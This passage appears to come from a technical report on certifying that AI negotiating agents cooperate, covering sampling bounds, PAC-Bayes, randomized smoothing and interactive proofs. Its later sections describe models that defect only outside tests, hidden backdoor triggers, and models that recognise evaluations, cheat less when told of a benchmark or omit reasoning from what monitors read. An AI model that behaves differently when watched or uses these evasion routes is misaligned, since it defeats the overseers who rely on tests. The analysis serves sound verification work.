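Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may cooperate in one run and defect in the next on the same prompt. The defection rate averages over both the inputs and these random choices. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separate the errors from these two sources for a model with 4 billion parameters. They ran the model 64 times on each of 4,096 prompts per subject, which made the error from its own randomness negligible, so the number of prompts determined how precise the guarantee could be.

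Repeated runs are therefore a poor substitute for new inputs. Suppose that an examiner runs 10 prompts 300 times each and sees no defections. A network that always defects on a quarter of all prompts, and never on the rest, has a 5.6 per cent chance of producing this result, which is the chance that all 10 prompts come from the harmless three quarters. At 95 per cent confidence, the 3,000 runs show only that the defection rate is at most 26 per cent. If each run had used a new prompt, the upper bound would be 0.1 per cent.

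Tests of one network also do not cover other networks from the same developer. Gros and colleagues trained the same type of agent ten times with different random seeds and measured the best agent separately from the average, because developers normally deploy the best one. A guarantee about the developer's models in general would need a random sample of models, and 3,000 tests of a single model would count as one observation. Further training also produces a new network. Couteau and colleagues point out that any change to the model, the input generator or the evaluation rule requires a new certificate.

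### PAC-Bayes bounds

The formulas so far apply only if the test inputs had no influence on the network. A developer with little labelled data may already have trained on all of it. PAC-Bayes bounds let the developer use the same data for training and for the guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker when the result of the training is more complicated.

The simplest version works as follows. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code that describes every possible network as a string of bits. A network whose description is L bits long receives a share δ × 2^(−L) of the failure probability. For a suitable code, the shares add up to at most δ, so the guarantees for all networks hold together, including the one for whichever network the training produces. If that network makes no errors on n examples, its certified error rate is about

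(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that even a model with billions of parameters can have a good guarantee if it makes few errors and compresses to a short description.

In practice, developers start from a fixed base model and describe only the changes. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, did this for models that judge whether another model's output is safe. With LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, the changes took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark. Even with some 300,000 examples, the certified upper limit on the error rate was 100 per cent, so the guarantee was empty. A much more compact method, which can describe the changes in as few as 80 bits, lowered that limit to between 17 and 23 per cent.

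Zhu and colleagues obtained guarantees for a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy.

These guarantees are far too loose for a player who can tolerate a defection rate of only 0.4 per cent. By the formula above, a change of 80 bits raises the defection rate that 3,000 clean examples can certify from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The guarantee may also cover a different network from the one in use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that earlier bounds for language models hold for compressed versions, such as a 2-bit version of LLaMA 2, but not necessarily for the originals.

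An examiner who can draw new inputs after the network is fixed doesn't need PAC-Bayes, because the calculation then doesn't depend on the network's complexity. Zhu and colleagues also show that complexity doesn't matter to the calculation for data from a new source. Lamb and colleagues compared their method with ordinary tests on data withheld from training. The ordinary tests gave tighter guarantees once the developer withheld about 10 per cent of the data on the two smallest benchmarks and about 1 per cent on a larger one. Fresh tests are the better choice for program games, because prompts for them are easy to generate.

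### Who draws the test inputs

Neither the owner of a network nor the rival should choose the test inputs alone. The owner could pick easy inputs or train the network on them beforehand. The rival could pick strange inputs that make a cooperative network fail, or use the tests to find out how the network negotiates.

Couteau and colleagues choose the inputs at random. The parties first fix the network, the evaluation rule, a program that generates inputs and a method for turning a random number into a list of inputs. Then they wait for a public random number, such as a lottery result or the output of a random beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. Anyone can reconstruct the list from that number. The network must be fixed first because an owner who saw the list beforehand could train it to cooperate only on those inputs.

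Two parties can also generate the number themselves with standard cryptography. Each secretly picks a number and sends the other a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Both then open their commitments and combine the numbers. The result is random if at least one of them chose at random. The party that opens last could refuse if it dislikes the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed test.

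The certificate covers only the inputs that the program can generate. Couteau and colleagues calculate that if the probability of any event differs by at most 1 percentage point between the real inputs and the generated ones, the true defection rate may be up to 1 percentage point above the certified rate.

### Developers who try until they pass

A developer whose network fails can train another and apply again. If each bad network has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 51 per cent after 14 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 100.

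The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of attempts K. The chance that at least one of K bad networks passes is at most the sum of their individual chances, so it stays below δ. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the same correction in a simplified form of poker. It tests an opponent's play for 30 possible departures from a reference strategy and divides a total error allowance of 5 per cent among them, or about 0.17 per cent each.

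With the correction, each attempt needs about ln(K/δ)/e clean tests. Certifying a defection rate of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 tests for a single attempt. If the examiner allows for 100 attempts, each takes about 7,600 tests, and for a million attempts, each takes only about 16,800. Lamb and colleagues account for selection the same way, by adding log₂ K bits to a model's description for a choice among K configurations. Each extra bit halves the model's share of δ, so log₂ K bits divide it by K.

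Only attempts at the official test count towards K. A developer may train a million networks, test them on its own inputs and submit the best one, and this still counts as one attempt because the examiner draws the official inputs afterwards. The correction fails if the developer can apply under several names or go from one examiner to another without anyone keeping count. If the total number of attempts is unknown in advance, the examiner can allot half of δ to the first attempt, a quarter to the second and so on. The tenth attempt then requires about 9,900 clean tests.

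Reusing the same inputs causes a further problem if the developer learns which of them its network failed, since it can then correct those cases alone. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, study procedures in which each question put to the data depends on the earlier answers. Answering k such questions reliably takes an amount of data that grows roughly with the square root of k. Checking the answers is much cheaper:

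1. The developer publishes the answers as a certificate.
2. A user follows the procedure with these answers to reconstruct all the questions.
3. The user then checks every answer at once on new data. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of k.

The user's data can come from a different distribution than the developer's. If the check succeeds, the result is valid for the user's distribution, so a rival could use its own prompts to check a developer's claims. However, the amount of data needed also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Verifying rates to within 0.1 percentage points would take on the order of a million samples, even for a small number of questions.

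### When the owner runs most of the tests

In computer science, interactive proofs let someone check the claims of a more powerful party by asking it questions. Goldwasser and colleagues applied them to machine learning, to check whether a model is nearly as good as the best model of its type. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026), Shafer gives the example of a seller who asks $1 million for a model with 80 per cent accuracy. The buyer can easily confirm the accuracy, but it is much harder to find out whether a better model was possible. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) prove that the data needed for any such check grows at least as fast as the square root of d, a measure of how rich the class of possible models is.

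A rival checking whether a network cooperates avoids this difficulty. The requirement is absolute, such as a defection rate of at most 0.1 per cent, so it doesn't matter how well other possible networks perform. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a few samples are enough to check a model when almost perfect performance is possible.

The owner's help is more useful when the claim is about a mid-range rate, such as "this network accepts a fair split in 80 per cent of negotiations". An auditor working alone needs a number of runs that grows with 1/g², where g is the difference the audit has to detect. Couteau and colleagues' protocol shifts most of the work to the owner. One version works as follows.

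1. A public random number fixes the list of test inputs. The owner runs the network on all of them and reports the total number of fair outcomes.
2. The owner divides this total into one figure for each half of the list. The auditor picks a half at random.
3. They continue in this way until one input is left. The auditor runs the network on it and compares the result with the owner's figure.
4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 many times with new random choices, and rejects the claim if any result does not match.

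If the owner exaggerates the total, the excess must appear in one half or the other at every split. Each repetition therefore exposes the lie with a probability at least equal to the exaggeration as a share of the list. For a difference of 1 percentage point and a 5 per cent chance of error in each of the two stages, sampling and checking, the formulas give about 295,000 runs for the owner and about 1,200 for the auditor. The owner's runs can also serve any number of later auditors.

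This saves the auditor no work when the claim is that a network never defects. If the network defects on 1 per cent of inputs, each direct test has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a defection, so the auditor could run 299 tests without the owner's help.

A bigger problem for negotiations in ordinary language may be agreeing on what counts as a defection. Couteau and colleagues allow the two sides to use different judges, but the difference they want to detect must be more than twice the judges' average disagreement. To distinguish a network that never defects from one that defects on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the judges must disagree in fewer than 1 case in 2,000. Current AI judges may not be that reliable. In one of Lamb and colleagues' comparisons, their compact judges were wrong in 16 to 29 per cent of test cases, depending on the benchmark. No judge is needed if the network has to end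 the negotiation with a formal choice of C or D.

A neutral arbiter can do even less work when two parties with opposed interests report to it. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) developed this idea in *Refereed Learning* for choosing the better of two models. To apply it to cooperation, the owner and the rival would both run the network on the same inputs and report the results. If their reports differ, the arbiter checks one disputed result and then relies on the party that was right. The guarantee requires at least one of them to be honest, so it would fail if they colluded.

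The verifier can itself be a neural network. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) train a weak network to check a stronger one's answers interactively, for example on whether a piece of code meets its specification. They point out that a verifier with a low average error can still accept wrong answers in some cases, and a strong opponent may be able to find those cases. One of their remedies is to train the verifier together with an adversary that searches for inputs on which the verifier fails. A rival who relied on such a verifier would also need evidence that it is reliable.

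### Binding the certificate to the running model

A certificate is worthless if the owner tests one network and uses another. Cryptography can prove that a particular computation took place, but Goldwasser and colleagues stress that such a proof is no evidence of a model's quality, since a company can follow the promised procedure exactly and still produce a bad model. The proof can be combined with tests, which show how often a particular network defects, to show that the tested network produced a given output.

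To combine them, the owner would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that in practice no other file shares. Every test result, and later the real decision, would come with a proof that the network with this fingerprint computed it from the agreed input. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the weights. Couteau and colleagues' protocol assumes that the model stays the same, and they call connecting it with such proofs one of the most important directions for further work.

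The fingerprint should cover more than the weights, because Lamb and colleagues' guarantees lapse if the system prompt or the method of choosing words changes. The random numbers that the network uses matter too. If a certified network defects in 0.1 per cent of runs, an owner who can rerun it with new random numbers will see a defection after about 1,000 runs on average, and can then submit that run with a valid proof.

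*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) raises the same problem for players who have agreed to choose their moves at random, because a single move does not show whether a player kept to the agreed probabilities. It suggests cryptographic protocols like those Blum published in 1983. If both sides generate the random numbers together and fix them before the real decision, the owner has only one valid run. The prompt must also be final by then, or the owner could keep rewording its part of the prompt until the network defects.

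## What randomized smoothing certifies

A counterpart that passes thousands of tests may still defect on an input that differs from a tested one by a few words. Randomized smoothing can rule this out near a chosen input. It replaces a network's answer with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and the size of the majority determines how far the input can change without altering the result. The method works for networks of any size, but the distances are short, and the guarantee covers only the vote, not the network's own answer.

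### From a majority vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version of randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They developed it for image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool with changes too small for a person to see. For a network that chooses between C and D, the method works as follows.

1. Write the input as a list of numbers, x.
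2. Add a random number to each entry, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The examiner chooses σ, which sets the size of the noise.
3. Run the network on many such noisy copies. The majority answer is the answer of the smoothed model.
4. Calculate p_A, a lower limit on the probability that the network gives this answer on a noisy copy. The calculation is the binomial one used for test runs, with failure probability δ.
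5. If p_A is above one half, certify the radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each entry.

Suppose the majority answer is C and someone moves the input by a distance s. The noisy copies then scatter around the new point. The examiner doesn't know which inputs make the network defect, so the proof must cover the worst arrangement, in which those inputs all lie together on the side the input moved towards. In that case the probability of C falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). C keeps its majority while this is above one half, which is true as long as s is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues prove that p_A alone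 cannot justify a larger radius. The argument holds whatever the network's structure.

If all 100,000 noisy copies lead to cooperation and δ is 0.001, then p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. The radius grows very slowly as the number of samples increases.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Certified radius, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
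| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Disagreement shrinks the radius much faster. The radius falls to about 2.3σ if 1 per cent of the 100,000 copies lead to defection, and to about 1.3σ if 10 per cent do.

The examiner can also raise σ, but the network then has to recognise its input through more noise. That noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 entries, so the noise moves it by a distance of about 388σ, roughly 100 times the largest radius the examiner can certify with 100,000 samples.

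### Results on images since 2019

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. A radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness steps, the full range, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps each. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

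Later researchers put a denoiser in front of the classifier. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes.

| Radius | Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
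|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 photographs, so each could be off by about 10 percentage points. The improvement is larger than that at every radius, but at a radius of 1 the smoothed classifier still has no certified correct answer for about a third of the photographs.

More noise allows certification at larger radii but lowers overall accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev measured this trade-off in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), using 10,000 samples per photograph. With σ at 0.5, the smoothed classifier was right on 74 per cent of photographs, but its certified accuracy at radius 2 was zero, because 10,000 samples can't certify a radius above 3.2σ, or 1.6. With σ at 1, certified accuracy at radius 2 rose to 24 per cent, but overall accuracy fell to 56 per cent. Using a second smoothed network to choose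 σ for each photograph gave 74 per cent overall and 17 per cent at radius 2. The failure probabilities of the two networks add up. The researchers formalised their proofs in Lean.

Some certificates avoid sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output provably cannot change faster than the input, so a single run gives a radius with no chance of error. Its network with 2 billion parameters reached 22.4 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, about a third of the best figure for smoothing. The design also excludes attention, the central component of language models, because nobody has a simple way to limit how fast attention's output changes.

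Smoothing still takes a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put the number of runs at 10,000 to 100,000 per input and note that a network usually needs training on noisy data to obtain a useful radius. Their faster method replaces most runs with a calculation that treats the network as nearly linear around the input. This may be adequate for operators checking networks they trained themselves. But a rival's network could be far from linear around the inputs that matter, so an examiner who distrusts the rival would do better to use the full number of runs.

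### Text, weights and training data

Random numbers can't be added to words, so smoothing for text needs a different kind of noise. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words (strictly, tokens) at random and takes the majority answer over the shortened texts. The certificate then covers changes up to a certain number of edits, instead of up to a certain distance.

The argument is short if the deletion rate is fixed and the edits only replace words. Suppose each word is deleted with probability 0.9 and someone replaces r words. With probability 0.9^r, all the replaced words are deleted, leaving the same text as without the edits. The probability of the majority answer therefore falls by at most 1 − 0.9^r. If it starts at 0.99, it stays above one half for up to six replacements. But the model has to answer correctly with nine in ten words missing. At a deletion rate of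 one half, this argument can't certify even one replacement.

Huang and colleagues adapt the deletion rate to the length of the text. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to going from one permitted replacement to only six.

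*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) masks random words and fills the gaps with similar ones. To show why protection is needed, the paper gives a review that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change a language model's judgement of whether the review is positive. The formula includes a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for how well the filled-in text preserves the model's answer, and the examiner has to supply its value. For a 100-word text with 90 words masked and a majority probability of at least 0.98, the certificate covers 26 changed words if γ is 0.5 but only 6 if γ is 1, which is the cautious value and the only safe one against a rival.

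Other researchers use smoothing to protect language models against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies that a model's classification of a prompt as safe or harmful withstands a limited number of token edits. According to *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), all earlier methods of this kind cover only one turn, whereas a negotiation has many. That paper extends the guarantees to whole conversations. For models that write free text rather than choose a label, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes choosing a suitable distribution of noisy prompts as an open problem.

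A network's weights are also a list of numbers, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to them too. The examiner would keep the prompt fixed, add noise to the weights and take a vote over the noisy networks. The result would hold for every network within the radius, so a certificate could remain valid after a small update. In practice, the update would have to be tiny. Suppose a network has a billion weights and still works when each carries noise of size 0.001. With 100,000 samples, the radius is about 0.004. Further training that changes every weight by only 0.00001 moves the network by about 0.3, more than 80 times the radius.

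The theorem could also cover training data if the "function" were the whole process of training a network and asking it one question. Each sample would then be a complete training run. Certifying a radius of 2.5σ would take about 1,000 training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

### Smoothing the counterpart's decision

In a program game, an examiner could use smoothing to make sure that small changes to the counterpart's input cannot turn cooperation into defection. Suppose the counterpart reads a list of numbers describing the game, and the examiner knows roughly what the list will be. If the counterpart cooperates on 100,000 out of 100,000 noisy copies of the examiner's estimate, the smoothed counterpart cooperates on every input within 3.8σ of that estimate, subject to the failure probability δ. This guarantee is stronger than a low defection rate because it holds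 even if an adversary picks the input from within that distance. In this respect, smoothing comes closer to the proof that FairBot uses, which concerns the actual input.

The examiner can repeat the procedure for many expected inputs with little reduction in the radius. For 1,000 inputs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

However, the counterpart has to commit to running the smoothed version. A network that defects on one input and cooperates everywhere else would still be certified at the full radius around that input, because adding noise to the input almost never leaves it unchanged. The smoothed model cooperates on that input, but the unsmoothed network defects. The vote needs only a few lines of ordinary code, which the other player can read. As with a network's other random choices, both sides must fix the noise in advance.

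Real votes use a limited number of samples, and an adversary can choose an input near the edge of the radius, where the vote is almost tied. Cohen and colleagues let the smoothed model abstain when a vote is too close. On ImageNet it abstained on 12 per cent of photographs with 100 samples and 1 per cent with 10,000. If an abstention counts as defection, honest counterparts sometimes defect by accident. A smaller radius solves this. With the figures above, a noisy copy cooperates with at least 90 per cent probability everywhere within 2.5σ, so a vote of 100 copies practically never fails.

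Conditional cooperation causes a more basic difficulty. The counterpart should cooperate if its prompt contains a valid certificate about the other player and defect otherwise. With a deletion rate of 90 per cent, at least nine in ten copies of the prompt lack the complete certificate. The smoothed version therefore does whatever the network does by default when it sees no certificate, so it either always defects or always cooperates. The examiner could exempt the certificate from the noise, but then the guarantee wouldn't cover changes to the certificate, the part of the prompt a dishonest player has the most reason to alter.

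A large radius is therefore not a sign of a good counterpart. A program that always cooperates and one that always defects both have an unlimited radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a classifier's certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere with probability 0.75, for example, obtains a certificate for every input, although its answers are useless. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. The equivalent for a conditional cooperator is to test it against both cooperators and defectors.

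The certificate also covers only a region around a particular input. A counterpart that cooperates throughout that region may defect on any input outside it, including one that contains a hidden trigger.

### Smoothing one's own recognition rule

A player could instead smooth the rule that decides which counterparts to accept. The rule's input would be a list of numbers describing the counterpart, such as its weights, and the vote would keep small differences in those numbers from changing the decision. This might fix the main weakness of Tennenholtz's copy-recognising programs, which defect on each other if one contains an extra space.

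Smoothing cannot help a rule that requires an exact match. A noisy copy of the weights never equals the original, so the rule rejects every noisy copy, and the smoothed version rejects everyone, including an exact copy. Smoothing therefore requires a rule that already tolerates noise. A rule that accepts every network within a fixed distance meets this condition, but its tolerance is known without sampling. Smoothing is more useful when the rule is a trained network and nobody can tell where its boundary lies. Malware detectors, which also classify program files, are a precedent, and Hu and colleagues cite a smoothed one.

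But the smoothed rule also ignores small differences that matter. For example, replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in the program "if the other program is identical, cooperate, otherwise defect" changes only one word. A rule that accepts the original and is certified against one-word changes must also accept the altered program, which always defects. The rule's detection rate q for this departure is therefore zero, but the running example requires at least 20 per cent. An owner who knows the radius also knows how much they can change the agreed program without any risk of rejection.

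Let h be the probability that the rule accepts a noisy copy of the counterpart. Instead of using a vote to turn h into a yes or no, the player could accept with probability h by running the rule on a single noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that moving the counterpart by a distance s changes Φ⁻¹(h) by at most s/σ. This limits how well the rule can separate honest counterparts from defectors. Suppose the rule accepts the agreed program 99 per cent of the time, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Deterrence then requires it to reject defectors at least 20.8 per cent of the time, so h must be at most 0.792 for them. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.792) is 0.81, this is possible only for defectors at least 1.5σ away. If a useful defector lies closer than that, the player has to lower σ, which makes the rule less tolerant of harmless differences.

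So the certificate is useful only if harmful changes are larger than harmless ones in the chosen measure, and often they are not. Cullen and colleagues point out that rotating or shifting an image can fall outside the usual certificates. Even adding one brightness step out of 255 to every colour value of a 224-by-224 image, which nobody would notice, moves it by about 1.5, beyond a radius of 1. Reordering the units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, greatly changes the list of weights without changing the network's behaviour, while a small change to the weights might reverse a decision.

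One remedy, from *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), is to add the noise inside a generator, a network that has learned which variations of an input to expect. The distance then reflects those variations. To apply this to recognition, a player would need many examples of harmless differences between cooperative networks.

A simpler choice is to describe each counterpart by how often it cooperates in a range of test situations. Two networks with different weights but the same behaviour would then be close together, and an open defector would be far from both. But like any test of behaviour, it misses a counterpart that defects only in the real game.

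## Defection that tests do not reveal

Neither sampling nor smoothing reveals a counterpart that defects only in the real game, because both measure behaviour on inputs that the examiner supplies. If the counterpart passes tests as often as an honest network does, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, however many tests the examiner runs. Cryptographers have proved that such networks can exist, and current language models often classify tasks as possible tests. Methods that search a network's weights for such behaviour have so far worked only on small models.

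### The undetectable-deviations theorem

Duclaux and colleagues study games in which each program receives a belief about its counterpart instead of the counterpart's code. The belief is a list of possible counterparts with a probability for each. It depends on the program the other player actually submitted, but several programs can lead to the same belief. For example, an examiner who sees only test results forms the same belief about any two networks that gave the same answers.

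A player has undetectable deviations if the player can always replace a program with another that looks exactly the same to the other side but makes whichever move the player prefers. Such a replacement must exist for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move the player might prefer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomises between programs) are exactly those of the original game.

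1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium, but the first player's move is not the best reply to the second player's move.
2. The first player can switch to a program that looks the same and makes the best reply.
3. The second player's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move as before.
4. The first player now earns more, so the two programs were not in equilibrium after all.

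The same argument applies to the second player, so in any equilibrium each player's move is a best reply to the other's. Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that ignore what they observe.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player has undetectable deviations. By the steps above, that player defects in every pure equilibrium. The other player would then get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects. So a company gains nothing from making its own network fully transparent if its rival's network can defect undetected.

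Randomising between programs does not help if the disguise is slightly better. Suppose the substitute looks the same as the original program but defects whatever belief it receives. Every opposing program then responds as before, and the player gains 1 point in each game where the original would have cooperated.

Under full transparency the theorem does not apply, because no two programs look the same. Black-box testing is an intermediate case, since an owner can change the network's answer on any input outside the test set without affecting the results. Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to a principle from the economics of contracts, which holds that an additional signal is useful only if it adds information about what the other party did. A thousand more tests add no such information if a disguised defector is certain to pass them.

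### How good the disguise has to be

The model of noisy checks leads to the same conclusion. A perfectly disguised defector sets off warnings exactly as often as an honest network, so the detection rate q equals the false alarm rate p. Keeping to the agreed program earns 5 − 4p, while always defecting earns 6 − 5p. Defecting therefore earns 1 − p more, and deterrence fails for every p below 1. When p is 1, every program rejects every other and nobody cooperates anyway. For general payoffs, the advantage of defecting is

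(1 − p)[(1 − p)(T − R) + p(P − S)],

which is positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma as long as p is below 1.

An imperfect disguise is much less useful. Suppose a network always defects in the real game, but occasionally mistakes a test for the real game and defects there too. A single defection in a test exposes it. In the running example, if there are no false alarms, the examiner can deter owners by exposing a fifth of these networks.

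| Number of tests | Slip rate per test at which the examiner exposes a fifth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 45 |
| 100 | 1 in 449 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4,482 |

A more cautious network could defect only when it sees a sign that the game is real. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, which runs a single simulation, this benefits the network if the sign is more than about five times as common in the real game as in the simulation. With n tests, a rare sign is about n times as likely to appear in at least one of them, so it must be more than about 5n times as common in the real game as in each test, or 5,000 times with 1,000 tests.

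These figures assume that slips on different tests are independent. If the examiner writes all the tests from one template, a network that recognises the template recognises every test. Adding more tests also doesn't help if the network defects only when it sees a sign that never appears in them.

### Hidden triggers that no examiner can find

An owner may be able to plant such a sign deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who orders a classifier from a dishonest maker. The maker adds a hidden trigger, or backdoor, that lets them change the classifier's answers at will. The trigger is undetectable if nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can distinguish the altered classifier from a clean one. The researchers prove that such triggers exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, though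 the exact result depends on what the client can see.

If the client can only query the classifier, the result covers every kind of model. The maker can alter any model so that no feasible search by queries finds an input on which it differs from the original. An examiner who runs tests without access to the weights is in the client's position, so the altered model passes whenever the original would.

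If the client also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain training methods, which build part of the network from random numbers. The maker can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Developers do not train large language models with these methods, so the proof doesn't show whether an owner could hide a trigger in a language model from someone who has its weights. If both sides generated the random numbers together and could verify that the training used them, this particular attack would fail.

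Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the result in 2024 to a wider class of networks whose weights the client can read. The maker of such a network first obfuscates it, rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it functions. In a program game, the other player could refuse to deal with an obfuscated network.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a client can sometimes neutralise a trigger without finding it. This works if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function. The client can work out the answer for one input from the network's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs, which are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The correct decisions about whether to cooperate with a particular counterpart probably don't follow such a pattern.

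The trigger also has to reach the network. An owner who writes part of the real prompt can include the trigger in that part. If the examiner writes the whole prompt, the owner has to rely on something that the real game will contain and the tests cannot, such as a reference to an event that happened after the tests.

### How often current models suspect a test

A language model may not need a planted trigger to hide defection from tests if it can infer from the prompt whether a task is a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, dates the problem to 2025. Hobbhahn recalls that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously raised the possibility that it was being tested in 1 or 2 per cent of cases. The rate later reached 20.6 per cent.

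The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release and published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese technology news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

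Percentages from different tests do not form a trend, and a lower figure can be misleading. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. These figures count only awareness that the model writes down, and models increasingly reason without writing. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

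Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a judge's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in 43 per cent of audit transcripts and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

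Evidence is mixed on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it). peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls the results very tentative.

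Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the description was correct.

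A network that behaves worse in tests than outside them raises a conditional cooperator's false alarm rate, while one that behaves better in tests lowers the detection rate. In peralice's experiment, an examiner who announced the benchmark would have measured about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the announcement. The developers of these models want them to behave consistently, but a rival could train a network to behave differently when tested.

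### What recognition does to the sampling guarantee

After n clean tests, the limit of 1/(n + 1) on the chance of being deceived holds only if the real decision is exchangeable with the tests. A network that can distinguish the real decision from the tests breaks this assumption. If it can always tell them apart, it can pass all n tests and then defect with certainty.

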